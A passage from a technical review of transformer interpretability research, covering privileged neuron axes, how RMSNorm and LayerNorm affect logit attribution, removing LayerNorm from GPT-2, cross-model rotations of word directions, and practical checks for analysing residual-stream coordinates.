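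Neurons can also replace the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons for each token and added a trained linear correction. This kept the model's predictions closer to the originals than a transcoder did, although the transcoder reproduced the MLP's output more precisely.

Transcoders do better than individual neurons at capturing rare, specific features. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect 1,500 particular word pairs. In 76% of cases, the best transcoder feature fired most strongly on the right pair, while neurons almost never did. Strongly firing neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features, but neurons were less interpretable at weaker levels. To translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons, while the transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons into a representation specific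 to "red". So some meaning lies between the neurons' axes. These comparisons rely on automated scores, and people did not systematically rate the features.

### Polysemantic neurons and arbitrary axes

Neuron 12056 in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B belongs to one of Arora and colleagues' verb-agreement circuits. It is polysemantic: its activation is negative on plural subjects in English and positive on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". It still helps determine which verb the model produces.

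Axes can be informative even when every neuron is polysemantic. Suppose a layer represents 100 independent features with 50 neurons, and each neuron adds up two of them. Its correlation with each of its two features is 0.71. If we rotate the layer at random, each new axis mixes all 100 features, and the best of the 50 axes has a correlation of about 0.25 with any particular feature. The native axes are therefore far more informative than random ones, although someone who sees a neuron fire can't tell which of its two features is present.

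No rotation could beat the native axes in this example, because each feature reaches the layer through only one neuron. So polysemantic axes alone don't explain why de Varda and colleagues' best rotations did so much better than native coordinates. In the residual stream, much of the information about their targets must be spread over many coordinates. Directions are better than single coordinates for finding a given feature there, even though the coordinates are not arbitrary.

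### Why models might share axes

The activation function has the clearest influence on whether MLP neurons are interpretable. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that a new activation function raised the share of neurons a person could quickly interpret from 35% to 60% without hurting performance. The new function may have done so partly by making other features harder to find.

*Contravariance Theory* explains how activation functions could also lead different networks to the same axes. Suppose the inputs to a ReLU layer in network B are a linear transformation of those in network A, and the same is true one layer later. $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ has a crease where $z_1=0$, while $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1+z_2)$ has one where $z_1+z_2=0$. A linear map can't move or remove a crease, so the two networks can match after the activation function only if their creases are already in the same places.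 Their neurons must therefore match one to one, apart from scaling.

This applies only to neurons that the task really uses, meaning that their input takes both signs and the next layer reads their output. If every network that solves the task needs at least $m$ such neurons in a layer, and network A has $d$ neurons there, the theorem guarantees

$$\text{share of matched axes}\;\ge\;\frac md$$

A task that needs 600 of 1,000 neurons would force at least 60% of the 1,000 to match. A harder task needs more neurons and leaves less freedom. A second theorem, which the paper calls "zippering", requires a linear match only at the last layer and derives the matches in earlier layers from it.

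The theorems concern networks that are close to the smallest possible for their task. GPT-2 may not be, which could be one reason Gurnee and colleagues found so few universal neurons. Their models shared the same task and architecture, which should have made universal neurons more likely.

The theorems also don't cover the residual stream, since no activation function acts on its coordinates. RMSNorm doesn't fix the axes there either, because without its gain it is rotation-equivariant and creates no creases. The small advantage that de Varda and colleagues found must therefore have another source. They propose checking whether the coordinates that recur across models are the ones that receive input from recurring MLP neurons.

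## How normalization affects methods that read directions

Methods that look for directions instead of single coordinates don't need to identify which axes are special, but normalization still affects them. Many of these methods treat the residual stream as a sum and measure each term's effect on the prediction. A normalization layer divides the sum by a number that depends on the whole vector, so the effect of each term depends on all the others.

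### Attributing a prediction to its parts

Direct logit attribution is the simplest method of this kind. The final residual-stream vector $r$ is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the attention heads and MLPs have written. The output head gives each word $t$ a score, or logit, by taking the dot product of the normalized vector with the word's own direction $u_t$. With RMSNorm, and with the gain folded into $u_t$, the logit splits into one share for each component $c$:

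$$\text{logit}_t=\frac{r\cdot u_t}{\mathrm{RMS}(r)}=\sum_c\frac{c\cdot u_t}{\mathrm{RMS}(r)}$$

Suppose the stream has two coordinates and the word's direction is (1, 0). An attention head writes (3, 0) and an MLP writes (0, 4). The sum is (3, 4), its root mean square is 3.54, and the logit is 0.85. Under the formula, the head contributes all 0.85 and the MLP contributes nothing. But if we delete the MLP's output, the root mean square falls to 2.12 and the logit rises to 1.41. The MLP was therefore lowering the logit by 0.57, even though it wrote nothing along the word's direction.

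The shares add up because the formula divides by the root mean square of the complete vector, even when we calculate the effect of removing one component. Researchers call this usual fix freezing the normalization scale. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes the LayerNorm version, which holds the standard deviation at its value from the forward pass. Anthropic's attribution graphs, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, also freeze the attention patterns, so each feature affects the next ones linearly on a given prompt.

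Holding the normalization scale fixed hides the effect of any component that works by changing it. The neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium, which makes predictions less certain by increasing LayerNorm's standard deviation, would appear to have almost no effect. An outlier dimension that controls the scale of the other dimensions would also look unimportant.

How much this matters depends on what we measure. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, split the effect of changing a vector from $h$ to $h'$ into two parts:

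$$\frac{h}{f(h)}-\frac{h'}{f(h')}=\frac{h-h'}{f(h)}+h'\left(\frac1{f(h)}-\frac1{f(h')}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the root mean square. The first part is the result with the scale frozen, and the second comes from the change in scale. In the toy example, the first part contributes 0 to the logit and the second contributes −0.57. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single sentences from prompts with yes-or-no questions, the second part had only a small effect on the difference between the two answers' logits.

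In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found a much larger error in GPT-2 Small. They subtracted each attention head's output from the final vector and compared the change in the correct word's logit with the estimate from direct logit attribution. On average, the estimate was off by 49% of the true change.

Part of this disagreement may come from measuring one logit instead of the difference between two. If all the logits are near −100, a 1% increase in the scale raises each of them by about 1. This is a large change in a single logit, but the difference between any two logits shrinks by only 1%, so the probabilities barely change.

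*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) treats the final rescaling as the mildest of three sources of error in tracing a head's contribution. The scaling factor is about the same for every head at a given token, so it doesn't change how the heads rank, but it makes the sizes of their contributions hard to compare between tokens. Later attention heads and MLPs cause larger errors by amplifying, cancelling or transforming what the head wrote.

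### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues then removed the problem at its source. They replaced LayerNorm's standard deviation with a constant $\bar\sigma$, its average over many tokens:

$$y_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\bar\sigma}+\beta_i$$

This operation is a fixed matrix multiplication plus a fixed vector, so the next weight matrix can absorb it. Replacing every normalization layer at once damaged the model beyond repair. The researchers therefore replaced one at a time and fine-tuned the model in between, starting with the layers in front of the MLPs and ending with the one before the output head. An extra loss term encouraged all tokens to have similar standard deviations. The process took 300 training steps for GPT-2 Small and 800 for GPT-2 XL.

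Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, fade out all the chosen normalization layers at the same time. Each of these layers outputs a weighted average of the normalized vector and a fixed rescaling of the original vector, and the weight on the normalized vector falls gradually from 1 to 0. The table shows the loss on OpenWebText, the text used for fine-tuning.

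| Model | LayerNorm kept | All removed, Baroni and colleagues | All but the last removed, Kanavalau and colleagues | All removed, Kanavalau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

Removing normalization raises the loss slightly, and longer fine-tuning didn't eliminate the increase in Baroni and colleagues' experiments. Their GPT-2 XL without normalization also failed badly on a few sequences from The Pile, a more varied collection of text. Its average loss there was 130, while its median loss was 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original model. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), a similar removal raised the loss of a GPT-2-sized model with a modified attention function by only 0.009.

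Kanavalau and colleagues use gradients to explain the special role of the last normalization layer. With that layer in place, lengthening the final vector doesn't change the output, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector's length is zero. Without the layer, a longer vector produces larger logits. Whenever the correct word already has the highest logit, larger logits make the model more confident and lower the loss, so the logits keep growing during training. To counter this, they add a loss term that keeps the vector's length near a fixed target.

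Baroni and colleagues' models without LayerNorm were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Three neurons in its last MLP that regulate confidence also stopped working. Holding any of them at its average value raised the loss of the original model but had no effect on the one without LayerNorm, as expected for neurons that act through LayerNorm's scale.

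Without LayerNorm, direct logit attribution became exact, because there was no longer a scale to freeze. That result follows from the algebra, so attribution patching was the more informative test. This method uses gradients to estimate the effect of copying an activation from one prompt into another. On 480 prompts about who gave what to whom, its estimates were no more accurate without LayerNorm, even though many researchers had blamed LayerNorm for its errors. Other nonlinear steps must cause most of those errors.

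Attention sinks mostly survived the removal of LayerNorm. The first token's vector grew to a length of about 3,600 in the original GPT-2 Medium but stayed between about 300 and 500 without LayerNorm. However, the share of heads with a sink at the first token fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. This agrees with Li's finding that sinks in GPT-2 survive the removal of massive activations. The loss term that evens out the tokens' standard deviations may have helped shrink the first token's vector, but the vector shrank in runs without that term too.

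Some researchers avoid this problem by training small models without normalization. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) does this and compares the results with those from models that use RMSNorm. The main patterns were the same with RMSNorm, but the differences between architectures were smaller, so effect sizes measured without normalization may not carry over to ordinary models.

### Why angles need normalization

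Removing normalization makes attribution easier, but as shown earlier, it also makes the angles between directions in the residual stream arbitrary. RMSNorm fixes these angles, so cosine similarities between directions are meaningful and we can compare them across models.

Murphy and Brostow use this to ask whether different models arrange words in the same way. For each word $t$, they compute the direction at layer $\ell$ that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, now or later in the text:

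$$v_t=J_\ell^{\top}u_t$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final residual stream, averaged over many texts. (They fold the last gain into $u_t$ and freeze the last scale, as in direct logit attribution.) If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold two models' centred vectors for the same words, the rotation that best maps one set onto the other is

$$R=UV^{\top},\qquad\text{where}\quad X^{\top}Y=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

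is a singular value decomposition. They fitted $R$ on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, for 56 pairings of 17 language models from different families. To steer a model towards a word, they added the rotated vector to its residual stream. They then recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed and compared these side effects with those of the model's own vector for the same word.

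In late layers, the rank correlation was 0.72 with the rotation and 0.78 with the best unconstrained linear map. In middle layers, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.85, respectively. The rotation achieved about 92% of the linear map's correlation in both cases, while rotations fitted on shuffled word pairs achieved none. In middle layers, the rotation was slightly better than the linear map at the main task, making the target word the top prediction in 95.5% of cases, compared with 91.7%.

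Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in scale. When Murphy and Brostow evened out each model's variance before fitting the rotation, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.84. Removing each model's ten strongest directions made the match slightly worse, so outliers don't explain why rotations fall short.

The same method works between text and images. When a vector for "elephant" minus "dog" from Llama 3.1 8B is rotated and added to the image patches inside Qwen3-VL, the output for a photo of a dog names an elephant. Across four source models and 24 such swaps, Qwen3-VL's output named the new object in 87% of tests. The match is weaker for image classifiers trained without text, where rotated vectors had 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors.

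Normalization makes this comparison possible, but it can't explain why the models agree. It fixes the angles inside each model separately, so the angles in two models could still be completely different. Murphy and Brostow suspect that models learn similar relations among concepts because they learn from the same world. They also trained image classifiers with DynamicTanh instead of LayerNorm, and rotations did as well compared with linear maps as they had with LayerNorm. This doesn't rule out a role for the architecture, because the changes of basis that DynamicTanh allows also preserve angles.

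The experiment gives little evidence about single coordinates. A rotation mixes all of them but preserves angles, so two models can have all the same angles even when no axis of one matches an axis of the other.

### An objection to linearity

Steering and attribution both seem to rely on the residual stream being linear. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt argues that it is linear only in a sense that isn't useful. The stream at a late layer is the sum of all earlier blocks' outputs. But adding a vector $v$ at an early layer doesn't simply change the late layer by $v$, because every block in between now has a different input and produces a different output. This is mainly due to the normalization layers and the MLPs. Hewitt adds that any network's activations are a weighted sum of its layers' outputs if we allow weights of zero, so being a sum is not a special property.

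Normalization alone breaks linearity. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns a stream of length 100 by 5.7 degrees, but a stream of length 1,000 by only 0.6 degrees. A steering vector that works on one token may therefore have almost no effect on another. This is one reason Murphy and Brostow set the length of theirs to the median length of the stream.

Hewitt writes the MLP with a normalization layer at its output, so what it adds to the residual stream is not linear even in its own neurons' activations. This applies to Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 but not to an ordinary pre-norm model, where the MLP adds the sum of its neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

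The main objection stands, and Hewitt concludes that steering and similar methods need experimental support. Some perform reasonably well in experiments. Murphy and Brostow used a purely linear formula to predict the side effects of steering in 19 language models, and the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the measured effects. The residual stream thus behaves roughly linearly for some purposes, although nothing in the architecture guarantees this.

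### Can directions be privileged too?

If angles are meaningful, some directions might be special even though they don't lie along any axis. Guda argues for this in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Guda removes from the residual stream the direction $u_t$ of the word a model is about to predict, then sorts the remaining directions by how much the activations vary along them across prompts. On a set of short questions, the highest-variance group had an effective dimension of about 4 in ten models of different widths.

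Guda then applied a fixed random rotation within one group at a time while the model generated text. Rotation keeps the vector's length the same, so it avoids the change in normalization scale that deletion would cause. Rotating the group with the most variance changed 64% of the outputs at the first token. Rotating the next group first changed the text after about six tokens on average, and rotating twelve random directions first changed it after about 23.

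These results are preliminary. A rotation moves the vector further when the group contains more of the vector's length, so the strongest group may matter most only because the disturbance was larger. Guda acknowledges that the random directions are not a clean control. The predicted word's direction was also 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variance. This is slightly more alignment than chance would give, since random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically within about a degree of perpendicular, though Guda finds the angles striking.

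It is also unclear how much the predicted word contributes. Sorting by variance alone reproduced between 46% and 80% of one geometric pattern, depending on the prompts, so removing the word's direction seems to add something. Guda hasn't yet tried removing a different word's direction, which would show whether the prediction itself matters. The interventions covered only one depth, and GPT-OSS 120B partly reversed the order of the groups.

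Even if the finding holds up, it would not conflict with claims about the native basis. Rotating the whole model would rotate these directions too, and they change with the prediction, so they don't form a fixed set of axes.

### Making the coordinates meaningful

Another approach is to train models whose coordinates are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After every AdamW step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream.

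They chose RMSNorm because it keeps zero coordinates at zero. RMSNorm turns (0, 0, 0, 4) into (0, 0, 0, 2), while LayerNorm turns it into (−0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73), so a block would receive nonzero values from coordinates that had been zero. RMSNorm's gains can also be folded into the next matrix without creating new nonzero weights, because they only scale its rows. Folding in LayerNorm's centring step would make many of the zero weights nonzero.

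The sparsity rule privileges the axes here, while RMSNorm again does not. The rule counts zeros in the stored weights, and a rotation would make almost all of them nonzero. The rotated model would therefore break the rule, even though it would compute the same function.

At the same pre-training loss, the circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models. Single coordinates of the residual stream often had clear meanings. In a circuit that decides how to close a list, three coordinates detect opening brackets and coordinate 1249 encodes the nesting depth. An attention head then compares this depth with an attention sink, which serves as a threshold. Because the depth is an average over the preceding tokens, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long lists would dilute it and cause the model to make mistakes.

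The kurtosis of the residual stream rose as the weights became sparser. Here, heavy tails accompany meaningful coordinates, whereas the outlier dimensions of ordinary models seem mostly to control scale. Gao and colleagues studied 20 simple tasks and chose which circuits to explain in detail partly because those circuits were simple. The sparse models are also very inefficient to train, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult.

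### Practical checks

We should fold the gains into weight matrices before comparing directions from them. Suppose a row of weights is (1, 1) but the gains in front of it are 1 and 0.01. The stored row points halfway between two axes, but the model reads the direction (1, 0.01), which is within a degree of the first axis. Output gains, as in Gemma 3, can't be folded in, so we have to include them when we calculate what a block adds to the stream.

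The first token needs separate treatment. If its vector has length 3,600 and the vectors of nine other tokens each have length 400, it contributes as much to the sentence's average as those nine combined, even if they all point the same way. An average over all ten tokens could reflect the start of the text more than its content. The same applies to delimiters with massive activations.

To support a claim about single coordinates, we should repeat the analysis on randomly rotated axes as a control. The repeat must search as many axes as the original, and we should rescale the coordinates to equal variance before rotating so that outliers don't distort the comparison. Rotation doesn't work as a control for sparse autoencoders, because they don't depend on the axes. Shuffling the labels, as Murphy and Brostow did with their word pairs, is a better test for them.

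Finally, researchers should report results both with and without the outlier dimensions, since a single coordinate can dominate a cosine similarity. When measuring stored activations, we can leave those coordinates out. In a running model, holding them at their average values is better than setting them to zero, because zeroing them would also change the normalization scale.
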